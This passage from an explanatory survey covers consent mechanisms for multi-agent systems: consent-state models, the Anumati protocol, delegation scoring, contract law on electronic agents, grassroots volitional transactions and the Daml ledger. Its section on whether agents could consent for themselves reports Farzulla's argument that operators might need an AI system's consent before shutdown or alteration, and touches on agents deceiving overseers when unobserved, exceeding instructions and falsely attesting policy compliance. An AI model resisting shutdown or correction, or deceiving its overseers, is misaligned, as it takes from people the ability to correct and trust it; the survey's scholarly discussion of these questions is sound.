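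N normally contains at least one authorisation and one commitment. The authorisation lets R perform t while the condition c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp holds, meaning that the starting condition is true and the expiry condition is not. The commitment obliges R to achieve the stated goal once R has brought about p. The two agents can add further norms. For example, someone who lends a friend a car for moving house might forbid the friend to park it in a dangerous street.

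### Facebook's face-tagging feature

Apeiron and colleagues test the model on an incident from a public database of AI failures. Facebook's early Tag Suggestions feature scanned photographs and suggested who was in them. It allegedly violated an Illinois law by storing biometric data without consent.

In the model, the user has sovereignty over the photograph, and background norms forbid Facebook from scanning it or storing biometric data from it. The user then authorises scanning, starting when the photograph is uploaded and ending if the user deletes the account. Facebook commits to suggesting a tag after each scan. The agreement does not lift the ban on storing biometric data, so Facebook still may not store it, even though the user agreed to the scan.

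A consent can be in one of seven states, and variations on the Facebook case illustrate all of them:

| State | What has happened | In the Facebook case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties are discussing terms | Facebook asks to scan the photo and collect biometric data |
| Deferred | They failed to agree | The user allows only the scan, and Facebook rejects that limit |
| Active | They agreed | Facebook accepts the limit |
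| Unrealised | The consent expired unused | The user deletes the account before the scan |
| Renegotiate | One party withdrew | The user changes the settings before the scan |
| Honoured | The receiver kept to all the norms | Facebook scans, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | The receiver or giver broke a norm | Facebook scans but suggests no tag |

All states except Negotiating and Active are final. A refusal is safe for the user because the ban on scanning stays in force.

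Four algorithms implement the model. The first looks up the owner of the resource, but returns the acting agent if that agent is the owner or already has consent. The second opens a negotiation in which the requesting agent must state its goal. The third combines the first two and lets the agent go ahead only if the consent becomes active. The fourth monitors active consents for expiry, violation, fulfilment and withdrawal, in that order.

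The monitor checks only the norms inside the agreement, which in the basic version of the example are one authorisation and one commitment. The ban on storing biometric data is a background norm, so the monitor would miss the conduct that made the incident notorious. The parties could fix this by writing the ban into their agreement, as the model permits. The commitment also has no deadline, so if the monitor ran after the scan but a second before the tag appeared, it would record a violation, which is a final state.

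Deception is harder to deal with. In the third algorithm, the requesting agent chooses which goal to state, and this need not be its real goal. The bakery could say it wants the brewery's delivery times to plan the yard when it really wants to win over the brewery's customers. The model can hold the bakery to its stated purpose, but it cannot establish that the bakery was honest. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet implemented the model in a working multi-agent system or tested it with users.

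### When the resource has several owners

The model assumes, for simplicity, that each resource has exactly one sovereign. The first algorithm depends on this assumption, and shared state breaks it.

Suppose the bakery wants to move its slot to five in the morning. If the resource is the bakery's own row in the timetable, the algorithm finds that the bakery owns it and needs no consent. If the resource is the loading bay, all five companies have a claim, so the algorithm can't find a single owner. If the resource is the neighbour's quiet night, the owner is obvious, but an action in the model names only one resource, and the bakery's agent would naturally name the row it is editing. The result therefore depends on which resource the action names, and the same problem arises with group photographs.

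A designer could extend the model by listing every resource that a change affects, opening a separate consent with each owner and going ahead only when every consent is active. But separate negotiations can produce incompatible terms. The brewery might agree only if the bakery's lorry leaves by half past six, and the neighbour only if it does not arrive before six. If loading takes 45 minutes, the bakery cannot meet both conditions, so it cannot go ahead even though both owners have consented. The three parties would have to negotiate together, but the record has places for only two.

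Withdrawal also becomes harder. The model lets either party withdraw while the consent is active, but in two-phase commit, a participant that has promised to make a change must wait for the outcome. A network that combined the two would have to tell the brewery, before it consents, when withdrawal stops being possible for everyone.

### Anumati and the terms of a service

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), named after the Sanskrit word for "consent", proposes an addition to two protocols that agents already use. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents advertise their abilities and send one another tasks, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Both can establish who is calling and whether the caller may use a function, but neither has a standard way to state what the caller may do with the result, such as storing it, combining it with other data or passing it on.

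Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The system could prove that users had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them. Unlike those users, a software agent can evaluate every clause and check the relevant one before each action. Anumati uses this ability to produce what Kadaboina calls proof of adherence.

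Suppose the brewery's agent offers its delivery forecasts to the bakery's agent. The exchange has three main records:

1. The brewery publishes a policy document. Each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation, for instance that users must delete forecasts after a week. The document has a version number and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. The bakery's agent sends back a consent record with an entry for every clause. The entry states whether the agent understood the clause, whether it disputes it and, if so, why. The overall decision is accepted, rejected or conditional.
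3. Before each use of the service, the bakery's agent writes an adherence event. This cites the relevant clause, gives a decision to permit, deny or escalate the action, and explains the reason in ordinary language.

Under conditional consent, the brewery's system blocks only the functions that a disputed clause governs. If the bakery disputes the deletion rule, it cannot fetch forecasts, but it can still ask whether the bay is free today. This is gentler than the usual choice between accepting every clause and leaving.

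The caller normally decides whether each action adheres to the policy, and the service only records the decision. In a stricter mode, the service evaluates the action itself and the caller must wait for permission. Kadaboina demonstrated the protocol with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a policy that banned the use of data for behavioural profiling. The protocol stopped a request labelled as profiling and allowed one labelled as statistical analysis. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it did not test a caller that lies about its purpose.

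Apeiron's model and Anumati assign consent to opposite parties. In Apeiron's model, the brewery consents to the use of its data. In Anumati, the "consent record" belongs to the bakery, which accepts the brewery's conditions, while the brewery gives its permission in advance through a published policy. This suits routine access to data but is a poor way to decide whether a lorry may arrive at five, because the brewery would want to consider that particular proposal. The bakery can't make a counter-offer either. It can dispute a clause, but then it loses a function, while the brewery can rewrite the policy on its own. Singh's complaint about terms that people cannot negotiate therefore also applies to agents.

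### What the model checking covers

Kadaboina described the life of a consent in TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying systems, and used a program called TLC to explore every situation that the specification allows within set limits. Nine properties held. Among them:

- No service call takes place without an accepted or conditional consent record.
- Every call follows a decision to permit it under an undisputed clause.
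- A disputed clause never leads to a decision to permit.
- Nobody can shorten the chain of consent records or the trail of adherence events.
- When a policy or the calling agent changes, a new consent record eventually follows.

The last of these assumes that a step which remains possible will eventually happen. The search was exhaustive within limits of three policy updates, two changes to the agent and four adherence events per consent, but it does not prove the properties for longer histories. It tests a description of the protocol, so it cannot show that a company's software follows the description or that an agent's entries are true.

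Checking the records takes little time. Validating a chain of 20 consent records took a median of 373 microseconds on a laptop, while a call to a remote service typically takes 20 to 100 milliseconds. These times do not include the extra network messages or signature checks.

The main weakness is that the agent attests to its own understanding. A malicious agent can mark a prohibition as understood and then break it, leaving the network with false evidence where it previously had none. Kadaboina replies that an agent which acknowledged a ban and ignored it has plainly acted in bad faith, so a court could deal with it more easily. That is a fair point if somebody discovers the breach, but the brewery may never find out that the bakery kept its forecasts.

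Honest agents can also misread a clause. A language model may read the same clause differently on two occasions, and Kadaboina recommends a deterministic program for real use. The reasons in the adherence events are free text, which other software cannot easily compare. A network could do better by giving the agent test cases, such as whether it may send Tuesday's forecast to the florist, and comparing its answers with the brewery's. This would give at least some evidence that the agent meets Singh's criterion of cognition.

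Kadaboina leaves several kinds of attack for later work, including false statements of intent, reuse of another agent's consent record, and lenient policies that become strict once callers depend on the service. The protocol's expected first users are agents inside one organisation's trust boundary, which is an easier case than five companies competing for a loading bay.

### Renewing and withdrawing consent

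Anumati requires fresh consent whenever the service publishes a new policy, the calling agent changes, or the agent starts working for a different principal. A change in the agent itself has no close parallel among people. An agent that accepted a ban on "aggregation" on Monday may run on a different model by Tuesday, one that interprets the word more narrowly. The consent record therefore includes a fingerprint of the agent's model identifier, tools, instructions and settings, and a changed fingerprint blocks further calls.

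The agent reports this fingerprint itself, and the service cannot check it. A provider could also update a model without changing its identifier, and the fingerprint would stay the same. But a trivial edit to the instructions is enough to interrupt a long task. Kadaboina has not settled which changes should count or whether an agent may finish work already under way.

A simple change of mind is not one of the three events, but Apeiron's model handles it directly by letting either party withdraw. The withdrawal must be observable, because otherwise a party could silently revoke consent and then accuse the other of a violation. The passage of time alone does not end consent. If a parent lends a child the car and goes to sleep, the permission continues through the night.

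Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, treats the age of a consent as a reason to doubt it, especially when agents delegate to one another. For example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". Hours later, the robot nurse passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which asks a bedside robot to administer it. The bedside robot has no record of what the patient said or meant. In Haklidir's design, agents may therefore pass a consent on only if the person who gave it has expressly allowed delegation.

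Where delegation is allowed, a score between 0 and 1 determines whether to ask again:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR measures how irreversible the action is, Δt the time since consent, D the length of the chain and A the vagueness of the original words. The weights add up to 1. For the medicine, Haklidir sets α, the weight on irreversibility, at 0.4 and the other weights at 0.2. Irreversibility contributes 0.24 to the score, the three hours since consent 0.075, the length of the chain 0.12 and the vague wording 0.06. The total of 0.495 is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask for consent again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215 and needs no new consent.

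These numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can change the result. If the patient had agreed to "daily care" just beforehand, the medicine would score 0.42 and pass, although the wording would be equally vague. A separate check does flag that medicine is missing from the list of authorised actions. Haklidir also requires fresh consent from the person for any action that cannot be undone, whatever the score.

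That rule transfers well to shared records. If the brewery withdraws its consent to a new timetable, the network can restore the old one the next day, but if it withdraws consent to the use of its order book after the bakery has read it, the bakery will still know what it contains. The brewery's agent could reasonably accept a trial week of earlier lorries under a general instruction, but it should ask the owner before disclosing the order book.

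EU data protection law gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time. Haklidir points out that the law covers data processing but not consent that one machine passes to another.

### How an agent's yes binds its principal

Singh places the two agents between two people, and the consent belongs to the people. Contract law in the United States is similar. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition". The drafters expected that software might one day learn and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition if it did.

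Section 14, as enacted in the Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (2000), allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The brewery's owner could therefore be bound by an agreement about lorries at five in the morning before learning that it exists.

The Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the ordinary law of contract in force. In Virginia, a separate law on computer information, the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-502.6. Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, lets courts grant relief when fraud or an electronic mistake produced the contract. Still, section 14 does not require the owner's awareness, so an agreement can bind without meeting several of Singh's criteria. The owner may have to honour an agreement they never validly consented to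 in Singh's sense.

Legal writers disagree more about when and how an agent can bind its principal than about whether it can. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts need not decide whether a machine is a person. The harder problem is determining when the principal agreed and how much the agent decided for itself, because an agent spreads acceptance over several moments and systems. Dahiyat (2020) raises the more basic question of whether contracts made by autonomous software meet the conditions for a valid contract.

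Agents can also exceed their instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an agent may fill gaps in its instructions and leave the user with unwanted obligations, though UETA lets users reverse some erroneous transactions. The software's provider, rather than the software, might then be the customer's legal agent and bear liability. Stanford Law School explains that a customer who approves the deal afterwards may lose the argument that the provider is liable, because a court could treat the approval as authority given late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that providers manage such risks partly through their own contract terms, which the user has probably also accepted with a click.

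### Objections to consent by proxy

Treating agents as representatives has the advantage that there is always a person or organisation to ask and to hold responsible, but it can be hard to tell how far a general instruction reaches. *The Axiom of Consent* accepts that someone may authorise a procedure instead of each decision, but Farzulla adds that consent in one area does not automatically extend to another, and that a delegation may outlast the consent behind it. If the brewery's owner told the agent in January to keep the yard running smoothly, that instruction hardly authorises a lorry at five in the morning in June.

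Stretching the instruction further would repeat an old problem in political theory. John Locke held that people consent to a government merely by living under it. Singh cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, because the same rules then apply to people whether or not they consent. A network that treats joining as consent to every later change is open to the same objection.

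A representative may also have divided loyalties. Pasquale worries about tools that flag objectionable contract terms for consumers. If the firms that write those terms also run the app stores, they have reason to promote lenient tools and make strict ones hard to find. In the warehouse, the brewery should be uneasy if it gets its agent free from the bakery's software supplier.

### Whether agents could consent for themselves

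*From Consent to Consideration* (Farzulla, 2025) argues that some future AI systems would be entitled to a say in how they are governed. The argument rests on whether anyone can legitimately govern them without their consent, not on whether they are conscious. The paper proposes four criteria: the system can suffer harm and acts as if it prefers to avoid it, pursues goals of its own, learns from experience, and builds a unified model of the world. It concludes that current language models do not meet them.

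Farzulla's follow-up a month later, *Stakes Without Voice* (2026), no longer considers that assumption safe, because agents with lasting memory and long-running goals show some of the signs. It proposes three levels of protection. At the lowest, operators would give notice and reasons before shutting a system down or substantially altering it. At the next, they would consult the system, and at the highest, they would need its consent to major changes.

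This would give the brewery's agent less influence over the loading bay than one might expect. Farzulla allows that a system could have a claim about its own continuation without having one about how resources are allocated. The brewery might have to justify erasing the agent's memory, while the owner alone decided about the five o'clock slot.

Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* offers some support, arguing that an individual's autonomy can merit respect even if nothing is good or bad for that individual. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, in effect reply that current systems have no genuine autonomy to respect, because they work within objectives their makers fixed in advance. Present-day agents do choose many of their own intermediate goals, so it is doubtful that "rigid" describes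 them well. But an agent that freely chooses how to get bread delivered by six is still serving the bakery's goal, and Farzulla's critics can object that it has no ends of its own.

One of Farzulla's criteria for genuine preferences is that a system behaves the same way when nobody is watching. This would expose a system that fakes preferences for an observer, but a kitchen timer would also pass, so identifying genuine preferences depends mostly on the other criteria. Farzulla also predicts that agents with a legitimate way to express preferences will deceive their overseers less when unobserved. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

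Farzulla also acknowledges critics who hold that having interests at stake may justify protection without justifying a vote, and does not claim to have answered them. Their point matters for people too, since a fixed ban on lorries before six would protect the neighbour's sleep without giving the neighbour a veto over the timetable.

*Stakes Without Voice* measures legitimacy by how closely each party's share of the decision matches its share of the stakes:

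L = 1 − ½ Σ |ŝᵢ − v̂ᵢ|

Here ŝᵢ is party i's share of the total stakes and v̂ᵢ its share of the voice. In the earlier example, the early slot is worth £1,000 to the bakery and costs the brewery £300. If we ignore the neighbour, five equal votes give L = 0.4, and splitting the decision equally between the bakery and the brewery gives 0.73. A perfect score of 1 requires the bakery to have 77 per cent of the voice, enough to overrule the brewery, the only company that loses. Matching voice to stakes is therefore quite different from requiring consent, and it favours whoever wants a change most.

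Giving agents standing would also make it easy to inflate the affected set. The bakery could start a thousand agents, all trained to want early deliveries. Farzulla anticipates abuse by owners and proposes long-term testing, independent guardians to speak for the systems, and continued liability for operators until a system can maintain itself. A guardian could stop the bakery from misreporting what its agents want, but an honest guardian would still have to report a thousand votes for five o'clock if the bakery had trained the agents to want it.

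## Transactions that wait for people's agreement: grassroots platforms

In two-phase commit, a yes vote shows only that a computer can make a change. Lewis-Pye and Shapiro (2026), in *Volitional Multiagent Atomic Transactions*, also require that certain people want the change. They use "agent" differently from how it has been used so far, to mean a person together with a machine, usually a smartphone. Earlier mathematical models of distributed systems treated people as an outside source of unpredictable inputs. Lewis-Pye and Shapiro make each person's willingness part of the system's state, so that a rule can require it.

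### Volitional states and guards

A person's volitional state is the set of changes the person is currently willing to see happen. A guarded transaction pairs a change in the machines' data with a guard, which is the set of people who must be willing before the transaction can happen.

In symbols, each person p has a volitional state vₚ and a machine with data mₚ. Suppose a transaction t would take the machines of its participants, Q, from data d to data d′, and its guard is G, which must be a subset of Q. The transaction can happen only when

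mₚ = dₚ for every p in Q, and [t] ∈ v_q for every q in G.

The first condition concerns the machines; for example, a payer must hold the coin that the payment would transfer. The second is that everyone in the guard is willing. When the transaction happens, all the participants' machines move to d′ in one step, and [t] disappears from every volitional state. The square brackets mean that a will covers a class of changes that the specification treats as the same. For instance, a will to befriend Bob holds regardless of who else Bob knows at the time.

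Besides these transactions, people can change their minds at any time by adding to or removing from their own volitional state, and this alters nothing else.

The main examples come from social networks and a form of personal money:

| Change | Who must be willing |
|---|---|
| Two people become friends | Both |
| Two friends stop being friends | Either |
| Two children become friends | Both children and both parents |
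| Someone mints new coins | The issuer |
| Two people swap coins or bonds | Both |
| Someone pays a person in that person's own coins | The payer |
| Someone redeems a coin | The holder of the coin |
| A phone moves its date forward | Nobody |

The coins are a kind of debt. As Shapiro explains in *Grassroots Bonds* (2026), any person or organisation can issue them, backed by the goods and services the issuer sells. If a florist and a bakery each mint 100 coins and swap them, each can buy from the other on credit. A payment doesn't need the payee's agreement because it only returns coins that the payee issued as debt. A bond is a coin that falls due on a later date.

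### One friendship from start to finish

Suppose Alice wants to befriend Bob, and later regrets it.

| Event | Alice's will | Bob's will | Friends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | No |
| Alice decides to befriend Bob | Befriend | None | No |
| Bob agrees | Befriend | Befriend | No |
| Their phones act | None | None | Yes |
| Alice decides to end it | Unfriend | None | Yes |
| Their phones act | None | None | No |

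If Alice changes her mind before Bob agrees, she removes her will and nothing else happens. She can still remove it after he agrees, as long as the phones have not yet carried out the transaction.

When the phones carry out a transaction, they also discharge the wills that allowed it. Otherwise, if Alice ended her friendship with Bob, her old will to befriend him would remain, and he could restore the friendship without asking her.

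A will stays in force until someone discharges or withdraws it. If Alice wills the friendship in January and Bob agrees in November, they become friends in November, whatever Bob has done in between. Under Haklidir's consent score, those ten months would be a reason to ask Alice again. Swaps have a similar weakness. A will to swap specifies the other party and the exact coins and bonds, but it would still stand if the other party had meanwhile minted a million more coins. The model allows wills to change at any time, so an app could make old ones lapse, but the rules do not require it.

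### Forming a tie takes everyone, ending it takes one

The January predecessor, Shapiro's *Grassroots Platforms with Atomic Transactions* (2026), described friendships, currencies and federations of communities. But its transactions had no volitional states, so the specification could not distinguish changes that need mutual consent from changes that one party can demand. Befriending, opening a credit line and joining a federation need mutual consent, while one party can demand to unfriend, redeem a coin or leave a federation.

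As a general rule, forming a tie requires everyone in it to agree, and any one of them can end it. Two people are friends, for example, only while both agree to be. This is much less dangerous than the liberum veto, because an objector can block only ties that would include them, and everyone else's arrangements continue.

The rule protects people who want to end a tie, but not those who want to keep it. If every other trader in a village drops the only carpenter, the carpenter loses all future credit and has no say. People may also threaten to drop someone to get their agreement to other things. This threat would not count as coercion under the definition used so far, because nobody is entitled to another person's friendship, but it could be just as effective.

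Debts fit the rule less well. Either party to an exchange of coins can close the credit by redeeming the coins it holds. But a lender holding a bond that is not yet due can only sell it to someone else, and the borrower cannot cancel it. This is sensible, since nobody would lend to a borrower who could end the debt at will.

In a federation, the parties are communities. Shapiro expects assemblies of about 100 members, chosen by lot, to decide for large communities, so a community can consent to a merger that some of its members oppose. An individual counts as a community of one and can therefore leave on their own. Lewis-Pye and Shapiro leave for future work any guards that consist of a supermajority or an assembly. Shapiro plans to build community government on a separate protocol, Constitutional Consensus.

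### What machines must do and people need not

In his tutorial slides *Volitional Agents and Grassroots Protocols*, Lewis-Pye calls a history of the system safe if the rules permit every step, live if no transaction stays ready forever without happening, and correct if it is both safe and live.

Two safety results follow from the rules. Friendship is always mutual, because everybody starts with an empty list of friends and each befriending or unfriending changes both people's lists in the same step. Money is conserved, because swaps, payments and redemptions only move coins and bonds between holders. The florist's coins in existence are therefore exactly the ones the florist has minted.

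Liveness requires that once Alice and Bob are both willing to be friends, and remain so, their phones eventually make them friends. It does not require people to decide anything. A brewery owner may think until Thursday or forever without breaking a rule, and only a machine that ignores people's wills is at fault. In Gray and Lamport's commit protocols, an owner who wanted until Thursday to think would look like a faulty computer. For a network that takes consent seriously, letting people take as long as they want to decide seems to be the framework's main advantage over ordinary commit protocols.

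It also means that nothing forces a decision, so the existing arrangement stands until everyone in the guard agrees. "Eventually" doesn't set a deadline for the machines either. The guarantees hold only for machines that follow the rules, and Lewis-Pye leaves faulty machines to studies of particular implementations.

### Why Bitcoin is not grassroots

Informally, a platform is grassroots if separate groups can each run it without the others and without any central resource except the network, and can also join up later. Lewis-Pye and Shapiro define this with two conditions:

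- The platform is *oblivious*. If two groups each run it correctly on their own, then interleaving their steps in any order gives a correct history of the combined system.
- The platform is *interactive*. When the groups meet, they can do something that neither could do alone.

Suppose two villages run the social network without knowing of each other. While a village runs alone, its people's volitional states can contain only transactions within that village. A friendship between people from different villages requires both to will it, and neither has, so it is never ready to happen and the phones run correctly without creating it. The network is therefore oblivious. It is also interactive, because two such people can form a friendship once they meet.

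The same reasoning applies to any platform on which every transaction between groups has at least one person in its guard. Even a weak consent requirement is therefore enough to keep groups independent. For example, a payment qualifies even though it does not need the payee's consent.

Bitcoin fails the first condition. All its participants keep copies of one ledger, and its rules require each new block of transactions to reach every correct participant eventually. Suppose each village has one of the starter computers that Bitcoin's software relies on. When someone in the first village produces a block, the rules require it to reach the second village, whether or not anyone there wants it. If the villages run separately, the block never arrives, so their combined history breaks the rules.

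A similar argument rules out distributed hash tables, which spread one global index over many computers, and the file-sharing system IPFS, which depends on such a table. Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers, is oblivious but not interactive, because two groups of users that each lack a server can do no more together than apart.

These proofs matter here because a very large number of people have an interest in how a single global record changes, and asking all of them before each change would be unworkable. Grassroots platforms make consent practical by dividing the shared state into small pieces, most of which concern only two people. Bitcoin can fail the test and still be a good design, since some records are useful only if everyone relies on the same version.

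The warehouse timetable fails the test too. Suppose the bakery and the florist kept one timetable for the bay while the brewery and the paint wholesaler kept another. Each pair could correctly assign the five o'clock slot, but the combined history would put two lorries in one bay. The five companies could still use guarded transactions, but they could not eliminate their shared state by dividing it between pairs.

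### From specification to working software

The programming language for these platforms is Grassroots Logic Programs, or GLP. According to Shapiro (2026), in *GLP*, each variable has a writer, which can set its value once, and a reader, which receives the value. If the writer and the reader are on different phones, the value travels as a message. A message may itself contain a writer, which works like a blank for the recipient to fill in. Befriending uses one of these blanks:

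1. Alice tells her phone to connect to Bob. The phone sends an introduction with a blank for the response and keeps the reader.
2. Bob's phone shows him the request as a question.
3. If Bob says yes, his phone creates a new channel and puts one end of it in the blank. If he says no, Alice learns that he has refused.
4. After a yes, both phones set up a permanent channel for messages and record the friendship.

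Alice expresses her will by sending a request, and Bob expresses his by answering it. Two people with a mutual friend can also connect through that friend, but both must still accept.

To carry out a change on two phones, one phone usually offers the transaction, the other accepts, and the first then commits or aborts. If Alice's phone makes the offer and stops after Bob accepts, Bob is left waiting without knowing the outcome, much like the participants in two-phase commit when the coordinator fails. He cannot withdraw his acceptance while he waits, although the specification lets people change their minds until the phones act.

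Lewis-Pye and Shapiro reply that a pending friendship does little harm, because Bob can end it if it finally goes through at a bad time. A pending swap could be more serious. Bob can mint more of his own bonds, but if he offered bonds issued by someone else, he may be unable to use them in the meantime. Putting the bonds in escrow would avoid the wait, but both sides would have to trust the third party holding them.

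AI has done much of the programming. Shapiro (2026), in *Implementing Grassroots Logic Programs*, sets out the mathematics that Anthropic's model Claude used to implement the language. The paper also proves that the multi-phone design follows the specification and remains grassroots. Running the software still exposed defects, several of them in the mathematics, so Shapiro revised the definitions.

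By July 2026 a version for ordinary computers was working. Lewis-Pye and Shapiro had listed a smartphone version among the working implementations in April, but in July Shapiro described it as still under development. In the social network program, each agent ran as a separate process, and the plan was to move the agents to separate phones later. A secure version, also unfinished, would use cryptographic identities and have the machines verify one another, so that participants could not secretly run different rules.

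Claude has also written GLP programs for friendships, child-safe networks, coins and bonds. In one demonstration, six agents trade in a village market, where they lend with interest, make payments, redeem coins and sell debts. AI also wrote the market scenario as a GLP program, so the demonstration shows that the transactions run but not how people would use their right to refuse. Shapiro thinks Scuttlebutt, an older social network, may be the only grassroots platform in use. In January he called it grassroots in spirit, because nobody had formally proved that it qualified.

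### Affected people outside the guard

Whoever writes the specification chooses the guards, and a guard can include only participants in the transaction. People who are affected by the transaction but don't participate in it have no say.

Shapiro's rules for selling debt don't require everyone affected to agree. If the florist borrows from the brewery, the brewery needs only the bakery's agreement to sell it the florist's bonds. The florist, who may have had good reasons not to borrow from the bakery, now owes it money. Ordinary lenders also often sell loans without asking the borrower, but under a rule that everyone affected must agree, leaving out the borrower would at least need a justification. Minting raises a similar question, because only the issuer has to agree to it, yet an issuer who mints far more coins than it can honour harms everyone who already holds them.

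Even ending a friendship can affect an outsider. Posts in a grassroots network travel from friend to friend. If Carol receives Bob's posts only through Alice, she stops receiving them when Alice and Bob end their friendship, even though she is not a participant in the unfriending.

The framework could accommodate many of these people. A participant's data need not change, so a specification could make the warehouse neighbour a participant and a guard without giving the neighbour a row in the timetable. Guards can also differ between changes, so the neighbour's will could be necessary only for slots before seven in the morning. But the author of the specification would have to think of the neighbour, and the neighbour would need a machine in the network. An AI that faithfully turns the specification into code will not add a neighbour the author left out.

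Adding guards also makes a transaction less likely to happen, because every guard must agree. If each person would independently agree nine times out of ten, adding both parents lowers the chance that two children become friends from 81 to 66 per cent. Many families would accept that reduction, but it would be hard to justify for a routine change that hardly affects the extra guards.

### Redemption and the earlier promise

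Anyone who holds a florist's coin may exchange it, one for one, for any coin or bond of their choice that the florist holds. The florist cannot refuse, because issuing a coin includes a promise to redeem it on these terms. Shapiro needs this rule to keep different people's coins equal in value and to let holders withdraw credit from someone they no longer trust.

The rules do limit how much the florist can owe. The florist holds all its coins at first, and a coin can first leave only through a swap the florist agreed to. Payments to the florist bring its coins back, and each redemption gives it one of its own coins for every coin or bond taken from it. Other people therefore can't hold more florist coins and bonds than the florist chose to release.

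The florist has much less control over what it gives up. Suppose it has released 100 coins and holds 50 coins from a thriving bakery and 50 from a failing furniture maker. The people who redeem first will take the bakery's coins. The rest are left with claims on the furniture maker, although none of them agreed to the earlier redemptions. Once people suspect trouble, they have a strong reason to redeem quickly, as in a bank run.

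A promise also covers only the rule that people accepted when they made it. In Shapiro's January version, a redeemer had to take back its own coins first if the issuer held any. The March version lets the redeemer choose any bond. Someone who issued coins under the January rule would have made a narrower promise, so applying the March rule to those coins would require new consent.

Lewis-Pye and Shapiro's specification also lets a lender redeem a bond early. Suppose the brewery lends the florist 100 brewery coins for 110 florist coins. Without a due date, the brewery could immediately redeem 100 of the florist coins for its own coins and keep the other 10. Bonds are meant to prevent this by making the brewery wait, in this case until December. But each phone keeps its own date, and the redeemer's phone determines whether a bond is due. That date can jump forward by any amount without anyone's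 consent, so if the brewery's phone jumps to December in June, the brewery can redeem at once without breaking any rule. Shapiro's March version rules this out by assuming a single global time. Requiring the bond to be due on the florist's phone too would also work, but a slow clock on that phone could then delay an honest redemption.

### Willingness under pressure

The model records whether people are willing but not how they came to be willing. If the bakery gets the brewery's agreement by threatening to take back the forklift, the liveness rule still requires the machines to carry out the change. Of Singh's criteria for valid consent, the model handles visibility well but leaves free will, truth and honesty to other safeguards.

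Because a person can end a friendship alone, someone threatened into one can leave it once the danger has passed. A coerced payment is harder to undo, because the recipient would have to agree to return the coins.

The model also does not establish who formed the will. Shapiro allows companies, banks and governments to issue coins, and each needs some way to decide what it wants. If the brewery's owner lets an AI agent operate the phone, the system records the agent's agreement as the brewery's will, even if the owner would have refused. Machines that check one another's software would not detect this. The phone could ask for the owner's fingerprint before important changes, which would at least show that the owner was present.

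## Contracts that need every signatory: the Daml language and the Canton ledger

Banks already use a ledger that rejects any change that certain parties have not authorized. It combines two products of the company Digital Asset. Daml is a programming language for writing contracts and stating who may change them, and Canton is the protocol that carries out the changes on the computers of the companies involved. Bernauer, Faro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Daml* that they modelled the language on contract law, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it.

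### Roles in a contract

Shared state on Canton consists of contracts. A contract may be an agreement between companies or an asset, such as a euro that a bank owes a customer. Nobody can edit a contract. A change archives the old contract, making it unusable, and usually creates a replacement. Each contract follows a template, which is code that lists the available *choices*, such as accepting an offer or transferring an asset.

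| Role | Meaning | If Alice offers Bob a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Party | An identity that can act on the ledger: a company, a person or one of their accounts | Alice and Bob |
| Signatory | A party that the contract binds, and whose authority is necessary to create or archive it | Alice |
| Observer | A party that learns when the contract begins and ends | Bob |
| Controller | A party that may exercise a particular choice | Bob, for accepting |
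| Stakeholder | Any signatory or observer | Alice and Bob |

A "stakeholder" here is a party named in the contract. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers anyone with something to lose. The warehouse neighbour has a large stake in a five o'clock lorry but would not be a stakeholder in the contract for it.

### When a change is valid

Digital Asset's *Integrity* sets three conditions for a valid ledger:

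- **Consistency.** Nobody uses a contract before its creation or after its archival. Alice can't give the same euro to two people.
- **Conformance.** Every action follows the contract's code. If the code for settling a swap makes two transfers, Bob can't record a settlement that contains only Alice's.
- **Authorisation.** Every party whose authority an action requires has given it.

Exercising a choice can trigger further actions, called its consequences, so a transaction has the shape of a tree. The authorisation rule applies to every action a in the tree:

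R(a) ⊆ A(a)

R(a) is the set of parties whose authority the action requires. These are the contract's signatories if the action creates a contract, and the choice's controllers if it exercises a choice. A(a) is the set of parties that have authorised the action. For an action at the top of the tree, these are the parties that submitted the transaction. For a consequence of a choice, they are the controllers who exercised the choice and the signatories of the contract that contains it, so a signatory's authority can take effect when someone else acts.

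### A swap between Alice and Bob

Canton Network's *Structure* applies these rules to a swap. Alice owns a euro issued by Bank 1, and Bob owns a dollar issued by Bank 2. Neither wants to hand over their money first.

1. Alice creates a proposal that names her euro and the dollar she expects in return. She is its only signatory.
2. Bob exercises a choice that accepts the proposal and settles the swap.
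3. His acceptance creates a swap agreement with both of them as signatories.
4. Settlement under that agreement transfers the euro to Bob and the dollar to Alice.

Steps 2 to 4 form one atomic transaction, so neither of them has to pay first. The main actions get their authority as follows:

| Action | Required | Who has authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and settle | Bob | Bob, by submitting the transaction |
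| Create the swap agreement | Alice and Bob | Alice, by signing the proposal, and Bob, by accepting it |
| Transfer Alice's euro | Alice | Alice and Bob, by signing the agreement |
| Create Bob's new euro | Bank 1 | Bank 1, by signing the old euro, and Alice, as its owner |
| Transfer Bob's dollar | Bob | Alice and Bob, by signing the agreement |
| Create Alice's new dollar | Bank 2 | Bank 2, by signing the old dollar, and Bob, as its owner |

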